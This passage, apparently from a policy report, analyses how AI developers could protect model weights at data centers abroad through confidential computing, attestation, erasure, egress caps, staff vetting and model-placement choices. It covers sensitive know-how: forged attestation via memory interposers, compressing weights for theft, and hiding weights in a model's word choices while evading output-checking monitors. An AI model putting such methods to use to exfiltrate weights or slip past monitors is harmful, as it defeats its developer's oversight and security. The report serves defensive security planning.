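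The operator runs the machine but never has the key that decrypts the weights. If the host state orders a local manager to hand over the weights, the manager can provide only an encrypted file. If the state orders the manager to install altered software, the software's fingerprint will no longer match the expected one, and the key server will not release the key the next time the machine starts.

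### Whom the developer still has to trust

With confidential computing, one company runs the chip, another secures it, and the customer controls the data (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025). The developer no longer has to trust the operator's administrators, but it still depends on several other parties.

| Party | What the developer relies on | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
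| Nvidia, and Intel or AMD | Secret signing keys and sound firmware | A thief with a signing key can make a fake machine look genuine |
| Chip factories and shippers | Nobody copies a chip's secret key or alters the chip | A thief can forge reports from that chip |
| The developer's own programmers | The approved software has no serious flaws | Weights can leak although every check succeeds |
| The key server's staff | They approve only the right software and machines | The key can go straight to the thief |
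| The operator | Nobody tampers with the machines | The thief may be able to read memory or forge reports |

Every check in the fourth step ultimately relies on a chip maker's signing keys, so stealing those keys would do the most damage. An intelligence service that had Nvidia's and Intel's signing keys could build an unprotected machine and certify it as a protected one. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American companies, so a Gulf government can't simply order them to help, as it might order a local operator. It would have to steal the keys or recruit someone who can use them.

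Outsiders can't verify much of Nvidia's system because most of it is closed. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 encrypts the contents of commands but leaves some surrounding information readable, and that an attacker might be able to repeat or reorder some commands. They reported these weaknesses to Nvidia. None of the weaknesses exposed a model's weights, but the researchers couldn't determine whether the route that carries weights into the accelerator is secure, because Nvidia hasn't published the software that controls it.

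Attestation also only identifies the software that is running. If the developer has approved a program with a flaw that lets attackers copy files, the reports will look normal even as they steal the weights. Limits on outgoing data can catch some of these thefts.

### Availability and cost

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reported that, as of September 2025, only Nvidia's confidential computing for AI accelerators was in large-scale use. Microsoft's and Google's clouds offered it on the H100. Since then, two companies have published tests on Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. In November 2025, Google announced Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on Google's own TPU chips with hardware isolation. Competing chips are harder to assess because there seem to be no comparable public performance tests for Google's system or for AMD's and Amazon's accelerators.

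Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, tested Blackwell B200 chips. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested the faster B300 for the company Phala. Each team compared the same hardware with the protection on and off.

| Test | Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | 35 to 39 percent |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, improved software | Under 1 percent |
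| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, long answers | About 3 percent |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, short answers | About 14 percent |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10 to 13 percent, and 24 percent in one low-precision setting |
| Yin and Wang | B300, standard software at full load | 13 to 27 percent |

The protection hardly slows the arithmetic. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, at 99.8 percent of normal speed. Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting data as it moves between the processor and the accelerators, or between accelerators. Standard software moves data in many small pieces and is designed to move several at once, but the encrypted route doesn't allow simultaneous transfers. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, changing one setting reduced the slowdown from about 21 percent to 9 percent.

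Both companies build confidential computing services, so they benefit from reporting low overhead, though they published the high figures too. Yin and Wang ran most of their tests only once. Still, the two studies found the same sources of delay, and a developer with good engineers can probably keep the overhead for inference below 10 percent. A company that installs standard software may lose a quarter of its capacity and be tempted to switch the protection off. Jain and colleagues write that most inference runs without confidential computing, and give its overhead as one reason.

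The evidence is weaker for systems with many chips. A model with one trillion one-byte parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Asad and Grunseid found 183 gigabytes of usable memory on each B200, so a server with eight of them has:

8 × 183 gigabytes = 1,464 gigabytes

That is enough for the model and some working data, but at two bytes per parameter the model would need a second server. The H100 left the links between accelerators in the same server unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts them, but on the B300 the operator's software controls the switches that connect the accelerators, and Yin and Wang found that the attestation reports don't cover this software. The developer can't confirm where the operator has routed its traffic, so it has to rely on the encryption.

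Confidential mode blocks the direct path from the network to an accelerator's memory, so data moving between servers has to take a slower route through the main processor. Neither company measured this slowdown. Large training runs use thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so it could be much worse than the 10 to 13 percent within one server. A newer standard would let accelerators and network cards connect directly to the protected area. Gu and colleagues note that Linux, the operating system on most servers, received the first parts of the support needed for this in February 2026. Confidential computing is a realistic option for inference abroad, but until the rest of that support is ready, it is unproven for training a frontier model there.

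### The physical attacks of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on confidential computing. Each requires access to the inside of a server, where the attacker places a device between the processor and its memory.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory type | DDR4 (older) | DDR4 | DDR5 (current) |
| Protection that failed | Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP | Intel's SGX | Intel's SGX and TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and, indirectly, Nvidia's attestation |
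| Equipment cost | Reportedly about $50 | Reportedly up to about $1,000 | Under $1,000 |

SGX protects a single program, while TDX and SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, as in the loading process above. The attacks exploit a weakness in server processors' memory encryption. The same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result, so an observer can recognize repetitions. Intel's older SGX for personal computers avoided this but protected at most 512 megabytes. Intel gave up that safeguard to protect up to a terabyte, according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026).

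An earlier published estimate put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from secondhand parts. They extracted an Intel attestation key from a machine with every security update installed, which let them sign false reports for machines with no protection. They also passed Nvidia's check while running AI software unprotected, by presenting another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own.

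For a developer abroad, the forged reports are worse than a leak from one machine's memory. They would carry valid signatures from Intel and Nvidia, so the key server in the United States would send the key to an unprotected computer. The thief could then read the weights without opening an accelerator. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated their attack on blockchain services and small AI applications, not on a frontier model.

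The vendors declined to treat the attacks as flaws in their products. Intel confirmed in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the method works on recent Xeon processors and repeated its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Nvidia does not seem to have published a similar bulletin. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that a software update can't fix the encryption in existing processors. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix.

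*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Milan was released in 2021, so a developer can avoid this attack by accepting only newer processors. But the attack shows that a chip's secret key may be vulnerable even if nobody opens the server.

None of these attacks read weights directly from an accelerator's memory, and researchers disagree about whether Blackwell chips encrypt that memory. According to *Confidential LLM Inference*, they do. Jain and colleagues state that on both the H100 and Blackwell, the weights in memory are unencrypted and protected only by access controls. Yin and Wang agree, but partly rely on Gu and colleagues, who tested only the H100. If the weights are unencrypted, someone who could probe the memory inside the chip package might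 read them. Gu and colleagues call this technically challenging and likely to destroy the chip. It would also require a laboratory, which a state can provide.

### When the attacker controls the building

Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for an ordinary cloud service. A company that rents a server from Microsoft mostly worries about hackers, other customers and dishonest administrators, and it can expect Microsoft to control physical access to the server. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes this as a trade-off in which vendors accepted weaker resistance to physical attacks to keep the protection fast. The cloud company therefore has to guard the hardware.

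At a foreign site, the company guarding the hardware may itself try to steal the weights, or it may have to obey a host state that wants them. Confidential computing still stops an administrator from copying the weights with a few commands. But Intel and AMD don't promise that it stops someone who can open the server, such as a technician sent by the host state.

Several proposals try to tie attestation to trusted places. Chuang and colleagues suggest having the key server refuse any processor that isn't on an approved list. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) links attestation reports to a known data center. Sakurai's version lets any organization sign a certificate for each of its processors, based on the chip's unique identification number. Checking the certificate took about five milliseconds in his tests.

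These lists help protect weights from a third state. Chinese agents, for example, could buy a server, extract its attestation key in their own laboratory and ask the developer's key server for the weights. The key server would reject the request if it had a list and the chip wasn't on it. But a list doesn't stop a host state from attacking an approved machine in its own country. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organization's machines, and leaves physical security to the organization.

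Technicians normally have to switch a server off to fit a device to its memory. This erases the weights from memory, and the server must request the key again when it restarts. The developer can therefore treat every unexplained restart as suspicious and withhold the key until someone it trusts has inspected the machine. This works less well at a site where servers fail every day, because a thief can disguise tampering as a repair. It also fails if someone altered the server before its first start. The thief needs to succeed only once, since a single server can hold the whole model.

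### Tamper detection, keys abroad and short leases

A tamper-detecting enclosure makes it harder to open a machine unnoticed. Banks keep their encryption keys in small devices called hardware security modules. The strictest level of the US government's standard for them, FIPS 140-3, requires an envelope that detects attempts to get in and erases the keys. An AI server is harder to enclose because it is large, gives off a lot of heat and needs repairs. Protecting only a small module that holds the key would leave the weights in the server's memory exposed, so the enclosure would have to cover at least the processors, the memory and the accelerators.

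False alarms are the main practical problem. Suppose a site has 1,000 enclosed servers and each gives one false alarm every five years:

1,000 ÷ 5 = 200 false alarms a year, or about four a week

Reloading a server can be quick. Yin and Wang loaded a model of about 63 gigabytes in 287 seconds with standard software and in 8.4 seconds with their own. At those speeds, a one-terabyte model would take about 75 minutes with the standard software and a little over two minutes with theirs, and eight accelerators loading in parallel should be faster. The inspection after each alarm would probably cost more than the downtime, so a developer with trusted inspectors nearby could tolerate sensitive alarms. Even a good enclosure probably only delays a capable state, since RAND judged that skilled states can defeat the tamper protection on security chips. But the delay is useful if the machine erases its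 keys in the meantime.

Keeping the key server outside the host country puts it beyond the reach of the host's police. The developer can log every request, require two employees to approve unusual ones and stop releasing keys within minutes. But these controls only work when a machine loads the model, because a server that is already running has the weights and doesn't need the key again. The site also depends on its connection to the United States, because a server that restarts during an outage can't reload the model. A spare key server in the host country would solve that problem but undo most of the protection, so the spare should be in a third country.

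Developers can also change encryption keys often, but this protects weights less than it protects most secrets. An old password stops working once it is changed, but anyone with an old key and a copy of the weights encrypted with it can still decrypt that copy and get the same model.

The developer can use a lease to limit the server's permission to keep running. The server has to ask for renewal at set intervals, perhaps every hour, with a fresh attestation report. If the developer refuses or doesn't answer, the server erases the weights and stops. The program that enforces the lease has to be part of the software that attestation checks, because otherwise the operator could remove it. A lease limits how long a seized server stays useful, but it can't recall weights that someone has already copied off the server.

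### Emergency erasure and the strikes of March 2026

If the disks hold only encrypted files, the quickest way to erase the weights is to destroy the keys and clear the memory. An encryption key is usually only 32 bytes, so a machine can overwrite it almost instantly. Gu and colleagues describe an H100 reset that deletes the session keys and wipes the GPU's memory before the rest of the server can read it. Memory chips also lose their contents soon after a power cut.

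Deciding who gives the order is harder. An employee on site may be under arrest or afraid of punishment. The developer can send the order from the United States, but officials who seize a building can cut its network connection first. In a military attack, the site may lose its staff, power and network at the same time.

The Iranian drone strikes on AWS facilities in March 2026 came close to that situation. Brookings reported that the strikes caused structural damage and cut power, and that fire suppression systems added water damage. Two of the damaged facilities were in the UAE, and in September AWS said it could not restore data held only in one of its zones there, EnterpriseAM reported. It isn't publicly known how long staff had to stay away, and there have been no reports of stolen weights.

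After a strike like this, technicians may be injured or evacuated, and the police may close the building. Firefighters, soldiers and salvage crews go in while the door locks and cameras have no power. A thief could carry out a server among the debris. Some machines might also keep running unattended on backup power, with readable weights in their memory. A plan that requires an employee to press a button would fail in all these cases.

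The erasure therefore has to happen by default. If a server keeps the key only in memory, a power cut erases the key. If the server loses its connection but keeps running, the lease expires and the server erases the weights. A tamper sensor needs its own battery so that it works when the building's power fails. The salvaged disks then contain only encrypted files, but the processors may still sign valid attestation reports, so the developer should immediately remove every machine at the site from its list of approved chips. Sakurai's design lets the organization revoke a certificate itself, which he expects to be faster than waiting for the chip maker to do it.

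Automatic erasure makes the service easier to disrupt. With a one-hour lease, a three-hour cable fault would shut down an undamaged site, and anyone able to cut the cable could cause this deliberately. With a one-day lease, the site would keep running through most faults, but a thief would have up to a day with a running server. A short lease is probably worth the outages for a model that the developer considers too dangerous to release.

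The developer has other copies of its weights, so it loses little when a server erases its copy, unlike the AWS customers who kept the only copy of their data in the UAE. But the developer can't confirm that an unresponsive server has erased its weights, because attestation requires a response from the server. Until someone recovers and examines the hardware, the developer has to assume that a missing server may have been running when a thief reached it.

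## Limiting what can leave the site and who can reach the weights

A thief who gets past the encryption still has to move roughly a terabyte of data out of the building. The developer can slow the theft by capping how much data leaves, and can also let fewer people near the machines.

### How long a copy takes

An output-rate limit is a cap on how much data can leave a system in a given time. The calculation behind it is simple:

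time to copy = size of the weights ÷ rate at which data leaves

Suppose a developer wants the theft of a one-terabyte model to take at least six months, or about 15.8 million seconds:

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 15,800,000 seconds = about 63,000 bytes (63 kilobytes) a second

Six months gives the developer time to notice the leak. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the stolen model may also be too outdated to be valuable by the time a slow leak is complete.

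But a site that serves customers has to send out a lot of data. If it produces a million tokens a second at four bytes each, it sends 4 megabytes a second:

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 4,000,000 bytes a second = 250,000 seconds, or about three days

With these illustrative numbers, a cap of 63 kilobytes a second would conflict with normal service, because the site could send only about 16,000 tokens a second, less than 2 percent of its traffic.

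The developer can reduce the traffic. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that text compresses much better than weights, so a site that compresses its answers can work under a tighter cap. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) suggests removing a model's "thinking" text from its answers before they leave the protected area. If such methods cut the traffic to a tenth, a terabyte could still leave the site in about 29 days.

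RAND suggests much stricter caps than the six-month example:

| Level | What the cap covers | Suggested cap | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | A server on which researchers run their own code with the weights | 1 percent of the weights' size a year | 100 years |
| SL4 | All network connections out of the protected area | 5 percent of the weights' size a year | 20 years |
| SL5 | Everything that leaves a completely isolated network, including drives and paper | 50 gigabytes a month | 20 months |

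For a one-terabyte model, the SL5 cap on outgoing data is looser, but several people have to review and approve whatever leaves. RAND's SL3 figures are not quite consistent, because RAND also suggests giving up to 50 researchers a gigabyte a month each, which could total 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 percent of the model.

The SL4 cap would allow a terabyte model's site to send out about 1.6 kilobytes, or 400 tokens, a second. No large commercial service could run on that. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output-rate limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. Given these numbers, a strict cap seems realistic at a site where a few researchers work with the model, but not at one that serves millions of customers.

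### How compression weakens the cap

A thief can shrink the weights before sending them. Companies compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed version to work immediately. A thief can compress the weights much further and repair the damage later with some more training.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimated what this does to the time a theft takes. They imagined a model with 1.8 trillion parameters at two bytes each. The attacker controls the server and 200,000 customer accounts, and hides the weights in a tenth of the data those accounts receive. Their assumptions give these times:

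| What each account receives a day | Uncompressed weights | Weights compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days | Under 4 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of voice | 6 days | Under 5 hours |

Image and voice outputs help a thief even more than compression does, because they provide much more data to hide the weights in. A foreign site that produces only text is therefore easier to protect.

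The evidence for extreme compression is limited. Brown and colleagues claim 16-fold to 100-fold compression with little loss. In their tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 1.6 points on a standard exam at about 14-fold compression. A 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 at about tenfold compression, though it received much less repair training. They base the claim that a 70-billion-parameter model could shrink 160-fold on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, and did not test that model on an exam. The ratios are also relative to a model stored at two bytes per parameter, so they would be half as large for a model already stored at one byte.

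Still, a developer should base its cap on less than the full file size. RAND advises assuming that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than they are in memory, partly because a thief might find a portion of a model useful. If they are ten times smaller, a thief could copy them in 18 days under the cap of 63 kilobytes a second, and extending that to six months would require a cap of about 6 kilobytes a second.

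Brown and colleagues also tried three defenses. Training a model to be harder to compress helped by only 3 to 10 percent. Constantly rearranging the weights, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together, could be undone. The most promising defense was a hidden mark in the weights that records which data center a copy came from. It took a tenth of a second to compute and survived ordinary retraining, but they didn't test it against a thief trying to remove it. A developer could use the mark to identify which foreign site had leaked, but only after obtaining the stolen copy, which an intelligence service would be unlikely to publish.

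### The conditions BIS wrote in 2025

A cap on outbound data that is loose enough for a busy site is too loose to protect the weights on its own, so the developer also has to restrict the form in which data can leave. BIS combined the two measures in January 2025, in Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the export rules. The supplement was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced and later rescinded, so no company has to meet these conditions. They are still a useful specification for a foreign site.

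Paragraph 15 required companies to store the most advanced models' weights on dedicated devices that no other organization used. For every interface through which someone could reach the weights, directly or indirectly, the company had to work out the data rate needed for its legitimate purpose, monitor the flow and cap it at that rate. If the weights could leave at that rate in six months or less, the company could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined interface that it had thoroughly reviewed.

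The six-month test was thus a threshold for stricter treatment, and a company could exceed it. With invented rates and a one-terabyte model, it would work like this:

| Interface | Rate it needs | Time to copy the weights | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' questions and answers | 4 megabytes a second | 3 days | Narrow, reviewed interface required |
| Engineers' graphical remote desktop | 500 kilobytes a second | 23 days | Too flexible to qualify as narrow, so the company must replace it |
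| Engineers' text-only console | 5 kilobytes a second | 6 years | Cap and monitoring are enough |
| System logs | 20 kilobytes a second | 19 months | Cap and monitoring are enough |

A narrow customer interface accepts and returns text but can't open files or run a customer's program. It needs careful review, because a function that seems harmless can be dangerous when someone uses it repeatedly. RAND gives the example of code that reads a single weight by its position, which an attacker could run repeatedly to copy all the weights. At SL4, RAND wants the interface built into simple, specialized hardware that can't run other programs.

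The cap is a safeguard in case the review missed a flaw in the interface. Without it, an attacker who exploited such a flaw could copy a terabyte out over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes.

BIS applied its test to each interface separately, so ten interfaces just under the threshold could together carry the weights out in 18 days. Similarly, if five sites each ran the model under the same cap, an attacker inside all of them could take the weights in about 36 days. BIS also didn't tell companies to allow for compression. A developer that borrows the test should apply it to the total across all interfaces and sites, including the management network, and use a tenth of the model's size to allow for compression.

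Paragraph 14 covered the rest of the data center. It required the security controls of FedRAMP High, the strictest baseline the US government sets for cloud services handling its unclassified data. BIS added nine controls from the same federal catalog, including test break-ins at the building and security rules for contractors' staff. Server rooms could not have windows. The site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or intrusion sensors with a 15-minute response. The company also needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, though BIS didn't explain how a company could stop its host government from seizing them.

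Every year, an outside assessor who was accredited by FedRAMP and had already certified a FedRAMP High cloud provider had to attest to all this. That is a serious check on the company's own claims, but an annual visit can easily miss a device installed the following week.

The BIS conditions fall somewhere between SL3 and SL4 on RAND's scale. RAND lists dedicated devices at SL3 and controls equivalent to FedRAMP High at SL4, but SL4 also includes a hardware cap on all outgoing data, which BIS didn't require. RAND would also physically isolate the machines more thoroughly by removing cameras, speakers and wireless parts, blocking USB ports, and banning phones and laptops from the area.

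### Catching weights hidden in ordinary answers

Even if a text interface has no flaws, a compromised server can hide data in the text it returns. A language model usually has several reasonable choices for the next word. The server could pick one word to signal a 0 and another to signal a 1, and the answer would still read normally.

Rinberg and colleagues propose checking a model's answers for hidden data by rerunning customers' questions on a trusted server. A model picks its words using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. With the same model, question and seed, the trusted server should pick almost the same words. A few will differ because chips round numbers slightly differently, so the method has to distinguish these harmless mismatches from suspicious ones. In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, the researchers estimated that an attacker could use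 less than 0.5 percent of the traffic for hidden data. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model from a site that sends out about a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

In a follow-up, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found the checking harder than earlier work suggested. When they turned the 2025 method into a simple alarm, it went off for nearly all harmless traffic and missed all attackers who didn't know the seed. Their own method, which adds up weak evidence over many answers, caught those attackers after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model, and raised no false alarms in the tests.

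Attackers who knew the seed did better, because they could hide data only where an innocent mismatch was likely. On one model, they sent 0.03 bits per token for 250 answers without setting off the alarm. At a site producing a million tokens a second, that would come to:

1,000,000 × 0.03 bits = 30,000 bits, or 3,750 bytes, a second

At this rate, an attacker would need about eight and a half years to leak a terabyte, or ten months with tenfold compression. This assumes that the attacker can use every answer and stay undetected for far more than the 250 answers the researchers tested, so the real threat is probably smaller. But leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens, or a few long answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that slow leaks can still carry small secrets.

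The trusted server also needs its own copy of the weights. For a site in the Gulf, the developer would probably keep that server in the United States and send a sample of questions and answers there. Some customers and some countries' data rules wouldn't allow that transfer.

### What developers have disclosed

In May 2025, Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for its most capable models at the time. They included requiring two people to approve access to weights, allowing only listed programs to run on employees' devices, and "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit the data leaving the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic's accompanying report describes these measures as protection against attackers who don't work for a state. The company's policy at the time also excluded insiders working for a state from the scope of its security standard, and those are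 the insiders a developer should worry about most at a foreign site.

In June 2024, OpenAI wrote that its research systems could send data only to approved internet addresses, and that access to stored weights required several people's approval. An address list stops a thief from sending the weights to his own server, but it doesn't limit how much data can go to an approved address.

Both accounts are more than a year old and describe the companies' security in general, so it's unclear which measures apply at data centers abroad. An Anthropic employee helped write both studies of data hidden in answers, which suggests that the company takes the problem seriously, but not that it uses either method.

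### Vetting staff without US clearances

The US government grants security clearances almost exclusively to American citizens, for classified work, after investigators check records and interview people who know the applicant. A developer can't get one for an Indian or Emirati technician in Abu Dhabi and has to rely on private background checks, references and police certificates. Much of the Gulf's workforce comes from abroad, so those certificates may come from several countries. They list convictions and won't show whether an intelligence service has recruited someone.

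BIS's paragraph 18 required a vetting plan for everyone with access to the building or its systems. It barred anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, from entering without an escort. Former employees of companies based in those places needed extra vetting. The company also had to screen staff against US sanctions lists and run a program to detect insider threats.

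These rules focused on China and other adversaries. They didn't exclude people who had worked for the host country's intelligence service, so a former Emirati intelligence officer could have qualified for unescorted access in Abu Dhabi. A developer that fears the host should also ask about those ties, although the host may control the records that would reveal them.

Local law limits what an employer can ask and whom it can reject. European Union law restricts the use of criminal records, and in Britain it is generally unlawful to turn down an applicant because of nationality. Paragraph 18 fits such laws better than a ban on certain nationalities, because it concerns where people have worked. Some countries also require companies to hire locally. In the UAE, private companies outside the free zones with at least 50 employees have to fill 10 percent of their skilled jobs with Emirati citizens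 by the end of 2026. A data center can meet such a quota by hiring citizens for jobs in planning or finance, without giving them access to the servers.

Giving fewer people access helps because vetting is unreliable. At SL3, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights under an output cap, at most 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 copy them. Some of its experts wanted only a few dozen people to have any access, while others called this unnecessary or impossible. RAND also recommends rescreening people with access every six months. A foreign inference site should need far fewer people with access than RAND's limits allow, since nobody there has to do research on the model.

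### Two-person approval, escorts and remote administration

With two-person approval, no employee can copy weights or change the software that protects them without a colleague's consent. The system has to enforce this itself, because a written rule won't stop someone who has the password. At SL4, RAND adds a waiting period of at least 24 hours before a change to the interface takes effect, so that others can see it and object.

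The two-person rule works because recruiting two people is harder and riskier than recruiting one. It works less well if both live in the host country, where the state can threaten both of them or order them to cooperate. At least one should therefore be in the United States or another country where the host state can't easily reach them.

Repairs still require someone on site. For an escorted repair, the developer's software first erases the weights from the machine. A trusted employee then watches the technician work, checks the serial numbers of new parts and keeps the old drives for destruction. The server gets its key back only after an inspection. Escorts are expensive. Keeping one on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week:

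168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 full-time employees, before holidays and sick leave

A developer can save money by leaving broken servers switched off and repairing them in batches during the day.

An escort must also understand what the technician is doing. In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. Americans with security clearances, called digital escorts, supervised the engineers and entered their commands, but many lacked the skills to tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft then stopped using engineers in China for that work. A guard watching a technician open an AI server could have the same problem.

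With remote administration, engineers in the United States run the software, while local staff only replace parts and have no passwords. This also keeps the developer's code off screens in the building. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that someone can learn valuable techniques just by seeing a screen.

But the remote connection becomes a target, because a hacker who steals an American engineer's login could control the foreign site. The connection should be a text console with a low cap on how much data it can send, and anything unusual should require approval from two people. When a program crashes, the system may save everything in its memory for engineers to study, and on an AI server that can include part of the model. These crash files should stay on the protected machines or leave out the weights.

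### When the host owns the building and the cables

Someone can get around a network cap by carrying the weights out on a portable drive. At one gigabyte a second, copying a terabyte takes about 17 minutes. Blocked ports, escorts and guards make this difficult for a technician acting alone. These measures offer much less protection against a host state that owns the building, because it can replace the guards, order the escort to leave or take the whole server.

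A host that owns the network links can raise the cap on outgoing data if the cap runs on the host's equipment. The developer should put the capping device inside its own locked, tamper-detecting cage, but the host could still try to connect another cable behind it. The host can also record all the traffic that leaves, so a compromised server could send it a message through the timing of data packets, which the host could read without opening a customer account.

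These controls do make secret theft harder for the host, which would have to get around the cap, the escorts and the approvals without setting off an alarm in the United States. But the host can cut the cable that carries the alarm, so the developer should treat an unexplained loss of contact as a possible break-in.

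## Choosing which models and workloads to place abroad

If a developer never sends a model's weights to Abu Dhabi, nobody can steal them there, even if the host state owns the building and the cables. The developer still has to protect its copies at home, and it may lose customers who need a local service. BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so developers largely decide what to send.

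### What a thief could find at each kind of site

| What the developer does | What the foreign site holds | What a thief gains | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves foreign users from the United States | No weights, at most a server that forwards questions and answers | Perhaps some customers' conversations | More delay, and some data laws forbid it |
| Sends only older or smaller models | Complete weights of models that rivals can nearly match | An unsupervised copy, but little or no lead | Customers get a weaker service |
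| Sends frontier models to answer customers | Complete weights of the best released model | A lead of several months | Every site needs strong controls |
| Trains models or does research | Unreleased weights, copies saved during training, training data and code | The longest lead, and methods for building the next model | More staff need access |

Brookings lists sabotage as well as theft among the dangers. If someone tampers with a model during training, every later copy may carry the flaw, including those in the United States, whereas the damage from tampering at a site that runs the model for customers can stay within that site.

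An older model can still be dangerous if stolen. A thief can remove its safety training, and might use its weights to find prompts that also get around the safeguards of newer models. A small model isn't necessarily safe to place abroad either. The developer may have trained it on the answers of its best model, so the developer should judge it by its abilities rather than its size.

Developers can also combine the options. A small model in the Gulf could answer routine questions and forward the hard ones to a larger model in Texas, if the law allows the customer's data to be sent there.

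### How fast a stolen model loses its lead

The value of a stolen model depends partly on what the thief could have downloaded for free. In September 2026, Mozilla estimated that open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, were three to six months behind the frontier. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap could grow to nine months, as the United States restricts Chinese companies' access to rented chips and American developers make distillation harder. Roughly:

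lead gained by the thief = gap between the frontier and open models − age of the stolen model

| When the thief takes the model | Lead if the gap is six months | Lead if the gap is nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Two months before release | 8 months | 11 months |
| On the day of release | 6 months | 9 months |
| Three months after release | 3 months | 6 months |
| Nine months after release | None | None |

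If a developer waits nine months before sending a model abroad, a thief would gain little from stealing it in either case. But if export controls slow Chinese developers further, older American models will stay ahead of freely available ones for longer, and the developer would have to wait longer to keep the risk low.

The gap between American and Chinese models is an average over many abilities. According to Tom's Hardware, recent Chinese models lag especially in cybersecurity, so an intelligence service might still want a nine-month-old American model for hacking. A developer should compare American and Chinese models on their most dangerous abilities before deciding that an American model is old enough to place abroad.

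### What an eleventh site adds

Suppose a developer runs its best model at ten sites. Each has a 1 percent chance of theft in a given year, and the chances are independent. These numbers are invented, since nobody has published reliable ones. The chance that a thief gets at least one copy is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096, or about 9.6 percent

The developer then adds an eleventh site, in a country where the chance is 5 percent:

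1 − (0.99¹⁰ × 0.95) = 0.141, or about 14 percent

That one site raises the total risk by almost half. An eleventh site as safe as the others would have raised it only to 10.5 percent. To bring the total back to 9.6 percent without closing the new site, the developer would have to halve the risk at each of the other ten, to about 0.49 percent.

The chances of theft at real sites aren't independent. In the extreme case, an attack that works at one of the ten safer sites works at all of them, and at the new one too. The total risk would then be 1 percent before the eleventh site opens and 5 percent afterwards. Both totals are lower than they would be if the chances were independent, but the weak site accounts for a larger share of the risk.

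The developer could instead put an older model at the eleventh site. The chance of losing the best model then stays at 9.6 percent, as long as nobody can use the new site to break into the others.

### When the distance matters to users

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, roughly two thirds of its speed in empty space. Abu Dhabi is about 11,000 kilometers from the data centers of Virginia, so a question and its answer together travel 22,000 kilometers:

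22,000 ÷ 200,000 = 0.11 seconds, or 110 milliseconds

The real delay is somewhat longer, because cables don't run straight and network equipment adds time. Setting up a secure connection also requires extra round trips. A forwarding server near the user can avoid most of these trips by keeping a connection to the United States open.

Someone using a chatbot would hardly notice the delay caused by distance. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, an answer of 500 tokens takes ten seconds, and the distance adds about 1 percent. The delay doesn't recur with every word, because the model sends the words in a continuous stream. It may occur more often when an AI agent works through a task in many steps. If the agent exchanges 200 messages with a computer in the Gulf, one after another, the distance adds 22 seconds, which is tolerable in a task that takes half an hour.

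Phillips-Robins and colleagues also conclude that delay isn't a significant factor in most uses of AI today. They expect it to matter more for live translation, industrial robots, self-driving cars and real-time intelligence analysis. People in conversation usually reply within about a fifth of a second, so a 110-millisecond delay over the cable would use up more than half of the time a voice assistant has to respond. A car at 100 kilometers an hour travels three meters during that delay, although it would make sense for the car's own computer to decide when to brake.

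Few of these uses justify sending a frontier model abroad. A large model often takes longer to compute an answer than the signal takes to cross the ocean, so a service that needs an instant reply probably needs a small model anyway. The developer could also serve the Gulf from an allied country closer to it. A data center in Frankfurt, under 5,000 kilometers from Abu Dhabi, would cut the round trip to about 50 milliseconds.

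### Where data has to stay in the country

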